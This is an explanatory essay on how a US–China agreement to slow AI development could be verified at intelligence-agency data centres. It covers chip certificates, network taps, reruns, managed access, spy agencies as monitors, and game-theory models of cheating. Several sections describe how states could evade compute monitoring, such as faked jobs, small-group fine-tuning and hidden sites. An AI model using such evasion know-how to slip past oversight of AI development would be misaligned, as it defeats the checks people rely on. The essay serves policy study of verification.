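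Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. Inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to question the Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office guarded him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of guilt. If the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security refused to open a data centre, it would be just as hard to tell whether the agency was hiding a violation or protecting other secrets.

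A host may also want to hide a weakness. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty opposed inspections partly because some of its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and it relied on other countries not knowing. An agency with fewer chips than its rivals assume would have the same motive.

Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of the problem, in which one state may cheat and the other watches for it. If we leave out the discount they apply to future gains, monitoring deters cheating when

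(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt to cheat in a given period, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. G is what the cheater gains by succeeding instead of being punished, k is the cost of trying, and S is the benefit created by the agreement, which cheating puts at risk. Suppose S is 1, G is 3 and k is 0.05. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring must catch at least 17 per cent of attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, it must catch at least 44 per cent.

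These figures set the minimum access that inspectors need, and the host's security limits how much it can allow. The more the watching state sees, the better it would do in a conflict, and beyond some point it would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If the host could safely allow only enough access to catch 30 per cent of attempts, the two states could control the slower technology but not the faster one, and AI is likely to be fast. In the model, everyone also learns immediately when a cheat succeeds. That assumption is reasonable for a government that wants to use a new weapon as leverage, but an agency with a secret code-breaking model would try to keep it hidden, so monitoring would have to catch more attempts than the formula gives.

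Negotiators can sometimes ease the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile facilities anywhere, at any time, then decided that it could not accept such visits to its own. It later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. This helped make the INF Treaty possible. The nuclear deal with Iran avoided the problem by closely monitoring reactors and centrifuge plants but, according to Coe and Vaynman, not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. An AI agreement that also left out intelligence sites would protect their secrets but leave the gap that sceptics describe. An AI equivalent of the missile sensor would show only whether forbidden training had taken place.

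### An intelligence data centre on two scales

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. Daley draws on two properties that Vaynman and Volpe identified. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a prohibited use from a permitted one. Integration is how many other activities rely on the same technology, and therefore how many unrelated secrets an inspection might expose. Agreements are easiest when the prohibited use is easy to distinguish and few other activities rely on the technology.

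Arms control agreements are hardest to reach when peaceful and military uses of a technology look alike and inspections would expose military secrets. American and Soviet negotiators failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and inspecting satellites would have revealed their many military uses.

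An intelligence data centre is close to this difficult case. From outside, translation and training look alike because they use the same chips. The difference is clearer inside the building, because thousands of chips in a large training run constantly exchange updates, while chips that answer separate requests mostly communicate within small groups. But an agency could fine-tune a finished model on one small group of chips, which would look much more like ordinary use.

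The bigger difficulty is that intercepted messages, lists of targets and code-breaking programs may all pass through the same machines. Before any inspector arrived, a government could reduce the risk of exposing them by moving its AI chips to a separate building and sending over only the material that needs translating. The site would then be a little more like a nuclear power station, where an inspector learns little about a country's armed forces. But the messages sent for translation would still be there, and the agency would have to pay for the building.

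### Six layers of verification

The most detailed technical design is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Baker and colleagues break verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that nobody has an undeclared cluster. A cheater would exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. The design has six layers, each of which could in principle cover all four tasks.

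| Layer | What it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records that the chips make of their own work | Needs years of research and perhaps new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips send one another | Small pilots; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors, with reruns | Power use and other physical signs, plus repeats of sampled work | Small pilots; nobody has solved the problem of faked work |
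| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to report | Available now, with uncertain results |
| Interviews | Whether staff give consistent accounts | Available now, with uncertain results |
| National intelligence | What rivals can find out by spying | In use now, with uncertain results |

The layers that rely on people need the least preparation, but secrecy laws and careful vetting weaken them at an intelligence agency. The technical layers would have to make up for this, but they are not ready. Baker and colleagues designed the system to catch work that occupies thousands of chips for several months. The 10,000 chips in the example could break MIRI's limit in about three days, so the system might miss the violation even if every part worked.

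### Sealed records

A chip could record its own work. A feature called secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved basic software. That software could then make the chip issue a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced which result. The chip would sign each certificate with a secret key so that any alteration could be detected.

The certificate could contain a hash of each file instead of the file itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters the file. The NSA could give inspectors millions of hashes without handing over any intercepts. If the inspectors later asked about one of the hashes, the agency would have to produce the file that matched it and could not substitute an innocent one.

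A second feature, Confidential Computing, would let both sides test that file without disclosing it. Each side supplies its material encrypted, and the chip runs a program both have approved and outputs only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted some versions of this to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

Present chips are probably not secure enough to resist a determined state. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security module in 2020, and Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Owners often cannot repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At an NSA site, the chips' designer, owner and operator would all be American, so China would suspect a hidden way to produce false certificates.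 The NSA would worry that an outsider with a say over approved software might use that power to steal data or switch the chips off.

### Measuring the machines from outside

Separate devices avoid some of these problems, because engineers can design them for security alone and both sides can examine them. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and inspectors compare the sample with the work the host has declared. Analog sensors record readings such as power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. If the host has declared only translation jobs, for example, and those jobs account for only 60 per cent of the electricity, inspectors can ask what used the rest.

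Network taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the host shares the key, and an intelligence agency would resist both. Power meters reveal much less secret information, but their readings are imprecise, and they probably could never expose a run that used 0.8 per cent of a site's yearly computing.

Scher and Thiergart favour a method that suits a secret site better because inspectors would not need to see any code. The host would divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry a small file such as a translated message, but groups that train a model together have to exchange updates to its weights, which are much larger. One full update to a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is 2,000 gigabytes and would take 23 days to send at one megabyte a second.

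China would still have two reasons for doubt. Developers are finding ways to compress updates and send them less often, so a link that is too slow for joint training today might be fast enough in three years. Each group could also train on its own. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 128 H100s would take more than seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about three weeks to reach 10^23, MIRI's separate limit for further training of an existing model. Slow links would therefore be more reliable at preventing the training of a large new model than further training of an existing one.

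### Rerunning a sample of the work

Inspectors could confirm that declared jobs were genuine by rerunning parts of them. They would choose a job at random, the host would supply its code, data and model, and a computer the inspectors trusted would rerun part of the job and compare the results.

The inspecting state would supply the computer and guard it against tampering. The host would control the room around it, block radio signals, search people as they left and allow only very little information out, ideally a single pass or fail result.

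The number of checks is manageable. If *n* random checks find no violation, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that violations make up less than about 3/*n* of the work. To rule out a run that used 0.8 per cent of a site's work, they would need about 375 clean checks.

Each check is reliable only if its test can tell real jobs from fake ones. A host might design code or data that makes a fake job look real, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes among the unsolved research problems. The NSA would also have to feed 375 batches of real intercepts into a machine that China supplied. Rerunning a code-breaking job would be even more sensitive, because the program would show which ciphers the agency can attack.

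Engineers have begun to build parts of this. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the hardware firm Amodo describes its own pilot, which combines reruns and network taps on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site at the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring devices on H100 servers and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo has an interest in sounding hopeful, and one rack is far smaller than a building with 10,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed would need years of research, although they thought engineers might design and test one kind of secure add-on processor in less than two years.

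Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on nuclear inspection devices that could confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without revealing a warhead's design. They built prototypes, but no treaty has used them.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Governments could also rely on rules about what inspectors may see. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows challenge inspections at any facility in a member state, declared or undeclared. CNS, a California research centre on weapons proliferation, describes them as a "safety net" behind routine inspections of declared plants.

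Under the convention's rules on managed access, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to checking for particular banned substances. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a limited number of rooms at random. If it keeps them out of a room altogether, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that nothing forbidden is happening there.

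Random selection would also work well in a data centre. If 10 of 100 racks were doing forbidden work and inspectors chose 20, they would pick at least one of the 10 about 90 per cent of the time. But they would then have to work out what the rack had been doing, and logging off the computers would remove much of the evidence. The host may also take up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country to let them inside the site's perimeter. Nerve agents can leave traces for much longer than that, but an agency could copy a model to another site and delete the original within hours. Managed access would therefore work much better at a site that had been handing over hashes all along.

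The procedure has not been tested in a real dispute. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first quarter-century. The *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) is the latest report on staff readiness from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention. Britain and other countries have rehearsed these inspections at sensitive government sites. Rehearsals can show how to cover secret documents, but they can't show whether an angry rival would accept being kept from seeing them.

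### Counting chips, switching them off, or sending a domestic inspector

An agreement could allow each country's intelligence services a fixed number of chips without requiring them to disclose what the chips are used for, so inspectors would only have to count them. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets each member keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. A fixed allowance would also hide an agency's capacity fairly well, because the agency could hold the full number of chips whether or not it needed them.

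The size of the allowance would depend on the training limit. About 80 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, and about 8,000 could perform 10^26. If each copy of a trillion-weight model needs 16 chips, the smaller allowance would run five copies and the larger one 500. Five copies would be of little use to an agency with thousands of analysts, so if a government accepted MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, its intelligence agencies would push hard for a larger allowance.

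A rival would worry that the agency was fine-tuning models on the exempt chips, or combining those chips with hidden ones. Better methods would also let the same chips achieve more each year. Negotiators could address some of these concerns by setting a single allowance, in FLOP per second, for all of a country's agencies and reducing it as methods improved. They would still have to agree on how fast methods were improving, and agencies might know more about that than they admitted.

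Chips outside the allowance could stay switched off unless the host opened them to inspection. Inspectors would disconnect the cabinets, seal them and leave cameras and power meters behind. They would learn how many chips the agency had but nothing about its work. The monitoring would have to be continuous, since the 10,000 chips in the example could finish a forbidden run between weekly visits. China would want to be sure that no second power supply bypassed the meters, but secretly restarting all the chips would take about 10 megawatts, which is hard to hide in a building that is supposed to be idle. The greater risk is an open breach, because a government that expelled the inspectors would have its chips back within days. The agency would also have to give up the permitted work it could have done on those chips.

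A domestic inspector would protect secrets best. An American official with full clearances could examine everything at the NSA site and send Beijing a simple verdict. This would help if the agency had disobeyed its own government, but not if the president had ordered the violation, because the inspector would work for the same president. Baker and colleagues mention a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. Coe and Vaynman warn that an outside monitor helps only if both sides trust it to report violations and keep out spies. The CIA's use of the Iraq inspections shows why a host might not trust one. A domestic inspector could make a verdict more credible by giving Beijing hashes of the evidence at the time of the inspection. A later investigation could then check whether the inspector had told the truth, though perhaps too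 late to matter.

### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues in his August 2026 article that better technology can make agreement harder, because the AI tools that detect a forbidden training run can also extract other secrets from the same data. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computers are. The host must also expect its rival to store the data and analyse it later with better tools.

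A host that fears this will release less. The rival is then less certain that the host is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital can demand more intrusive checks, which frightens the host further. Daley writes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

The domestic part of this cycle has a precedent in the debates over a nuclear test ban, when opponents pointed out that a country could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. The method was real, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so opponents could choose the ones that made cheating look easiest. Critics of an AI agreement could argue the same way about every imaginable method of fooling a power meter.

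As a remedy, Daley proposes a requirement he calls filterability, under which the host should be able to check what the monitoring system collected, kept and passed on without trusting the inspectors' discretion. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of secrets in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would work against a state's spies across a whole agreement. Daley expects filterability to slow the cycle but not end it.

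Others reply that governments would accept the intrusion if they wanted an agreement badly enough. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that does not yet exist, and Choussat and Khoja's plan for whole-lab inspection depends on the same idea. The INF Treaty offers some support, since Soviet leaders dropped their long-standing opposition to inspections after concluding that the military was mostly protecting its own bureaucratic excess and incompetence. A serious AI accident might similarly change governments' minds.

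That reply is stronger for companies than for intelligence agencies. The Soviet leadership opened missile facilities after deciding that inspections would do little harm to the balance of power. Political will can lead a government to accept a risk like that. But an agency that showed a rival which of the rival's codes it had broken would almost certainly suffer immediate harm, because the rival would change them.

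Daley's cycle is also not inevitable. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a tool that detects more cheating without exposing anything else makes agreement easier, so negotiators' choice of tools matters a great deal. Counting chips, slowing the links between them and sealing idle cabinets all reveal little to a rival's analysts, while detailed logs of a site's activity reveal a lot. The less revealing checks also need the least new technology, but an agency would have to do its permitted work with fewer chips, or with chips it could no longer link freely.

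## Intelligence agencies as the monitors of an agreement

Inspectors can check a data centre only if they know where it is. If a government has hidden the site, that information would probably come from spies. The NSA and China's Ministry of State Security would be among the hardest bodies for a slowdown agreement to bind, but also among the most likely to find each other's secret programmes. Arms control has relied on intelligence agencies in this way for half a century.

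### The clauses that protect spying

States watch one another with "national technical means", which include photographic satellites, radar and electronic surveillance. Washington and Moscow would use them even without a treaty to verify, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The vague name suited both governments. The United States did not officially admit until 1978 that it photographed other countries from space.

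According to the physicists Garwin and Sagdeev, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) was the first treaty to accept this kind of spying openly and ban interference with it. The two governments signed it on the same day as the *Interim Agreement* (1972) on offensive missiles, and both contain the same three promises. Each side would use its national technical means in line with international law, would not interfere with the other's, and would not use "deliberate concealment measures" to defeat them. The promises reappear in later treaties up to New START, the *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* of 2010.

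The ban on concealment had exceptions. The 1972 ban did not require either side to change its existing construction practices, and New START allowed covers at missile bases and shelters against the weather. During the 1970s the United States put large shelters over missile silos while crews worked on them. Soviet officials complained through the two countries' commission for such disputes, and the Americans eventually cut the shelters' size by about half.

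START also covered the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. The treaty banned any practice that denied the other side full access to this data, according to a State Department summary quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *New START*.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the American and Russian nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than 50 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). The United States and China have never had such a treaty with each other.

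### What a clause for AI would protect

MIRI's draft treaty copies the three promises, and Scher and colleagues define national technical means to include cyber and signals capabilities as well as satellites.

The old wording would work fairly well for satellites. Governments could promise not to dazzle each other's satellites with lasers, roof over cooling equipment or disguise a data centre as a warehouse. An analyst who saw workers hiding chillers under a false roof could report a violation without proving what the chips were doing. But if the clause exempted existing construction practices, as the 1972 agreements did, an agency that already built underground could keep doing so.

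Hacking is a more difficult case. The draft protects only methods consistent with international law, and governments disagree about whether that law lets them break into foreign computers to spy. If the clause did protect hacking, a Chinese lab that fixed the flaw the NSA had used to get in might be guilty of interference. Leaving the flaw open would also help anyone who wanted to steal the lab's model weights. Negotiators would do better to leave ordinary computer security unrestricted and adapt the rule on missile tests, for example by requiring data centres to transmit their power readings in a form the other side can read.

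The earlier clauses did not protect human spies. MIRI's draft might, because its whistleblower protection covers people who take evidence of a violation to another member state. A Chinese technician who told the CIA about a forbidden training run could claim that protection, though the Chinese government would almost certainly call the technician a spy.

### Why proposals leave the spying to states

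*Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives two reasons for relying on national agencies. The agencies have spent decades building abilities that no international body has, and an international body with permission to spy would expose every member to a new risk. Scher and colleagues add that an international spy service of the necessary quality would be unprecedented, and they consider it unnecessary because governments that feared superintelligence would watch their rivals anyway. Their draft agreement therefore encourages members to share what they find but doesn't oblige them to spy.

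Governments have resisted much milder ideas. In 1978 France proposed an international agency that would monitor arms agreements with its own satellites. A United Nations study found the plan feasible, but both superpowers opposed it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* explains that the IAEA depends on voluntary tips from national intelligence services to find undeclared nuclear sites. In February 1993, American officials showed the IAEA's board satellite pictures of two suspected waste sites in North Korea, and the agency then demanded a special inspection. The journal Russia in Global Affairs states that almost all the board's findings that a country had broken its safeguards obligations drew on information from third parties.

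Inspectors' dependence on national intelligence agencies causes resentment. By 2012, Russian diplomats were complaining about "intelligence-driven" inspections (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). After Israeli agents took a large archive of nuclear documents from Tehran in 2018, Iran said the documents were fabricated and did not entitle inspectors to visit the sites they mentioned. Inspectors eventually took samples at several suspected sites and found particles of uranium that Iran had not declared. The samples were more persuasive than the documents because other governments could believe them without trusting Israel.

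### Evidence that an agency keeps to itself

An agency that shares intelligence may reveal how it collected it. In December 1995 the American ambassador in Delhi showed Indian officials satellite pictures of preparations for a nuclear test. India called off the test, but its engineers learned from the pictures what the satellites could see. They later did much of their work at night and put equipment back in place before morning. When India tested in May 1998, it took the CIA by surprise.

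The risk would be greater with a human source inside a small AI programme. If only 30 people knew about a forbidden run, almost any detail could help the host government work out who had reported it.

Agencies also hold back evidence for political reasons. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert, and the United States waited until 24 April 2008 to tell the IAEA that it had been an unfinished nuclear reactor. American officials said they had feared that publicity would provoke Syria to retaliate. *Statement by IAEA Director General Mohamed ElBaradei* deplored the delay because it had kept inspectors from checking the claim in time. When inspectors reached the site in June, Syria had cleared it and put up another building. The IAEA did not conclude until 2011 that the bombed building had very likely been a reactor.

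An agency can often protect its source by giving inspectors an address and letting them collect their own evidence. If the secret evidence itself matters, a small panel could examine it and publish only a conclusion. Similarly, after a missile shot down Flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014, American officials gave investigators a written statement about the launch site and let a Dutch prosecutor examine the secret material behind it. But the Netherlands is an American ally. A panel for a US–China agreement would need members whom both governments trusted with their secrets, and there may be very few such people.

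### The mistake over Iraq

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies jointly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Much of the evidence for biological weapons came from an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence would not let the CIA interview. The CIA also thought Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to make centrifuges, although specialists at the US Energy Department thought the tubes were better suited to rockets. After the March 2003 invasion, search teams found no weapons stockpiles or revived nuclear programme.

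A presidential commission reported in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but said they had worked in an atmosphere that did not encourage doubt. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry found in 2016 that the government had presented the evidence about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty.

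Similar mistakes about AI are easy to imagine. The Congressional Research Service describes deciding whether another country has complied as "essentially a political, rather than technical, process", because some doubt nearly always remains. A president who wanted to leave an agreement might choose to treat a facility as a secret training site when it could equally be a cryptocurrency mine.

Intelligence services are less likely to all make the same mistake if they work independently. If each of three services had a 20 per cent chance of wrongly accusing a country, and their errors were unrelated, all three would do so only 0.8 per cent of the time. But if all three relied on the same defector, the chance could be close to 20 per cent. Before the Iraq war, several governments believed that Iraq had banned weapons, partly because their agencies had exchanged reports, so their agreement was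 weaker evidence than it seemed.

Inspectors assessed the nuclear question more accurately. They returned to Iraq in November 2002, and on 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. He also said documents describing a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. The United States and its allies still invaded within two weeks.

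MIRI's draft would allow a repeat of this, since a government that believed it had "credible evidence" could attack a data centre before the Executive Council voted. Requiring an inspection first would help prevent a mistaken attack but would also give a real violator time to copy the model elsewhere.

### Agencies do not report on themselves

The NSA searches for Chinese secrets and protects its own, so it would not tell Beijing about a forbidden training run in an NSA building. Intelligence officials have misinformed even their own legislature. In March 2013 Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Three months later, Snowden's leaks showed that the answer was false. Clapper apologised and said he had been thinking of a different programme.

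An agency's own interests can also distort what it reports about a rival. In the late 1950s, US Air Force intelligence gave some of the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force while the Air Force was seeking money for its own missiles. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, American analysts estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. An agency with a secret AI programme would have a similar motive to exaggerate what the other side was doing.

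When an agency will not report its own secret programmes, the best remedy is a rival that is trying to expose them. China's Ministry of State Security has every reason to look for a programme that the NSA would not report, and the NSA has the same reason to look for one in China. American allies would be less useful to Beijing. Britain's GCHQ works closely with the NSA and might well learn of a secret American programme, but it would be very unlikely to tell China.

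Even a rival that discovers a secret programme may not expose it. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft. American officials knew but did not publicise it, because they feared that voters would demand a wider war. If American and Chinese agencies each discovered the other's AI programme, both might keep quiet rather than accept an agreement that shut both programmes down.

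Scher suggests using international search warrants to get around governments that police themselves too leniently. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, would approve each search. The accused agency would no longer make that decision, but the judge would still need someone to identify the places to search.

### Spying with the inspectors' data

Inspectors collect information that intelligence agencies also want. When the original START treaty was about to expire in 2009, Senator Jon Kyl warned that the United States would lose an important source of information about Russian nuclear forces. Access to such information was part of the appeal of the missile treaties, since both sides gained it.

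In Iraq, the overlap between spying and monitoring ruined the inspections. The Washington Post reported in 1999 that American intelligence had used inspectors' visits for its own ends and had also hidden antennas in the relay stations for the UN's monitoring cameras to listen to Iraqi military communications. The inspectors had left in December 1998, and Iraq did not let any back for almost four years.

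The UN replaced the inspection body with one whose staff worked for the UN rather than on loan from governments. The new body's head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should flow in only one direction, from governments to inspectors.

MIRI's draft agreement would give the United States and China everything its technical body collected. Scher and colleagues want this because neither country would trust an intermediary to decide what it could see. But if Brazil joined and declared its data centres, the NSA and China's Ministry of State Security would both receive the addresses, along with any monitoring data and inspection results.

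The United States and China would at least be exposed to each other, so each might hold back for fear of retaliation. Brazil could not make a comparable threat. A fairer rule might give the two powers unfiltered data about each other but only findings of compliance or violation about other countries.

### States that must trust a stronger service

A country with a weak intelligence service could rely on the rivalry between the two countries with the strongest ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that it might trust the United States and China to catch each other cheating, because each would be acting in its own interest.

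That reasoning is sound if the country only needs to know that somebody is monitoring, but it is less useful when one power makes an accusation and the other denies it. In early 2003 Chile and Mexico had seats on the Security Council but could not independently check the American claims about Iraq. They wanted to give the inspectors more time and refused to support a resolution authorising war. Their position would have been much weaker without inspectors who reported to the whole Council.

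Weaker states could also jointly buy commercial satellite images, or insist on shared data. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already sends readings from its stations to any member that wants them. Neither method would reveal a small AI site or help much if the United States and China had quietly agreed to ignore each other's programmes.

### How rival agencies could restrain each other

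In 1995, no treaty forbade the nuclear test India was preparing, because India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty or any ban on underground tests. It stopped because another country had noticed the preparations and was ready to impose consequences. An intelligence agency that ignored an AI treaty, or that no treaty covered, could be restrained in the same way. The NSA might decide against a large secret training run if its leaders thought Chinese intelligence would discover it and Beijing would respond by resuming its own large runs.

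This kind of restraint depends on what the agency expects its rival to detect. It would be strongest for a project that uses a cluster of 100,000 chips, and much weaker for one that uses a few hundred chips and a handful of trusted staff. Intelligence agencies are also unusually good at hiding from each other, because they use the same detection methods in their own work.

The threat also has to be believable without revealing too much. A government could privately name one hidden building to show that it was watching, and keep quiet about the others. It might lose a source, as the Americans lost their advantage over India, but the other agency would have to wonder what else the government knew. India's restraint lasted less than two and a half years, which was a modest delay for a missile or a bomb, but a delay that long could cover several generations of models in a secret AI programme.

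## Whether a state would cheat and whether it would matter

A rival can deter a secret AI programme only if the government behind it expects to lose more from discovery than it would gain from success. Sceptics assume instead that governments have reason to cheat and that undetected cheating would bring a decisive advantage. The larger the advantage, the more reason a government has to cheat. Fear of losing control of AI gives governments a reason not to cheat, and several researchers have tried to work out how much fear would be enough to stop them.

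### When cheating pays whatever the rival does

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled two countries that each choose between cautious and accelerated development. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Accelerating improves a country's chance of getting there first, but it also imposes a cost on both countries, through misuse, loss of control or conflict. Against a cautious rival, accelerating pays if

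extra chance of coming first × extra value of coming first > cost of the added risk.

Suppose coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent. It gains 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If the expected loss from the added risk is less than 1.6, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each accelerates whatever the other does. If the loss is greater, neither wants to be the first to break a mutual slowdown, though each would still accelerate if it expected the other to.

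A small secret programme would improve a country's chances much less. If it raised them only from 50 to 52 per cent, the gain would be 0.16. The programme would probably add less danger too, so the balance between gain and danger might not change, but the government would have much less reason to risk exposure. Monitoring that keeps secret programmes small can weaken the motive for starting one, even if it never finds any.

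Countries that deal with each other for years can threaten to punish cheating later. Abraham and colleagues point out that AGI would arrive only once and end these repeated dealings, so the threat works best while AGI still seems distant. It also works only if each country can detect cheating by the other.

### When both prefer restraint but fear deception

According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the situation may be closer to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a rabbit alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will go for the rabbit. In the essay's model, a country that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to cheat if

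chance of losing control > *W* / (*W* + *D*),

where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from losing control. If the harm is nine times as large as the prize, a 10 per cent chance is enough. Amodei and Musk have both given probabilities of at least 10 per cent, though what matters here is what presidents and intelligence chiefs believe.

The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%". His threshold would be roughly right if the harm were no larger than the prize. Ash also worried that a rival could build the system in secret and keep control of it, leaving the other side no way to retaliate. In the essay's model, the prospect of losing doesn't tempt a country to cheat if it trusts its rival, but it does make trust harder.

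The same model also gives the level of suspicion at which a government would stop pausing. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1 and catastrophe is worth −9. If the chance of losing control is 20 per cent, a government does better to keep pausing as long as it thinks there is less than a 56 per cent chance that its rival is secretly building. If the chance of losing control is 12 per cent, that threshold falls to about 19 per cent. Real governments could tolerate more suspicion than this, because the model assumes that a secret project is as likely to succeed as an open one. But governments that greatly fear losing control would still need less verification than those barely worried enough to pause.

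American officials have given reasons for not pausing that fit both games. On 8 September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Taken literally, that reason fits the stag hunt, since proof of Chinese restraint would remove it. Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins fits the other game, since it is a reason to keep going even if China stopped.

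### The Leuven model's four outcomes

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, combined these possibilities in one model. Most of them work at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, or at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe. Their preprint uses four parameters:

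- The **capability gap** is how far the leading state is ahead.
- The **winner's advantage** runs from 0, if the loser does just as well, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- The **cost of uncontrolled superintelligence** is measured against the value of a safe win, and can exceed it.
- **Technological uncertainty** is doubt about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

Each state then chooses to race or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins has none. Four outcomes are possible:

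| Outcome | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to; otherwise both race |
| Preemption | Both race |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

The preprint's formulas give two boundaries for equally capable states when the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty. Both states race if the harm from a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and both pause if it would be more than about 8.9 times that value. Between those boundaries the outcome depends on trust, so evidence about secret programmes would matter most there. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

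Subversion, where the laggard races while the leader pauses, happens only when the leader is far ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states raced or both paused. Subversion raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The laggard will race, and the leader will still pause, if a catastrophe would be between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

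In The New Indian Express, the public policy specialist Aditya Sinha wrote that Amodei's plan assumes Subversion, since Amodei expects China to keep going and wants to hold it back with chip controls. Sinha argued that, in the model, only greater fear of catastrophe would make the laggard stop. The formulas support this. Even if the gap grows until the leader would win 98 per cent of equal contests, the laggard still has a motive to race, though racing gives it only about an 8 per cent chance of winning. Chip controls might therefore make cheating much less dangerous without removing the motive for it.

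The model treats each state as a single rational actor, so it can't represent an agency that hides a project from its own president. The states also choose only once, and neither has to detect what the other is doing. The 15 per cent risk is the preprint's estimate, based on several surveys of researchers. If the risk were 5 per cent, the cost at which two equal states stop being certain to race would rise from 1.6 to 2.9 times the value of a safe win.

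### Whether fear removes the motive

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the belief driving the race, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, also makes racing self-defeating. Superintelligence would bring that advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when people would be most likely to lose control of it. Two well-informed governments should therefore both prefer restraint. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also found that dangers that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects that leaders who thought superintelligence would probably kill everybody would take extreme measures against anyone who tried to build it.

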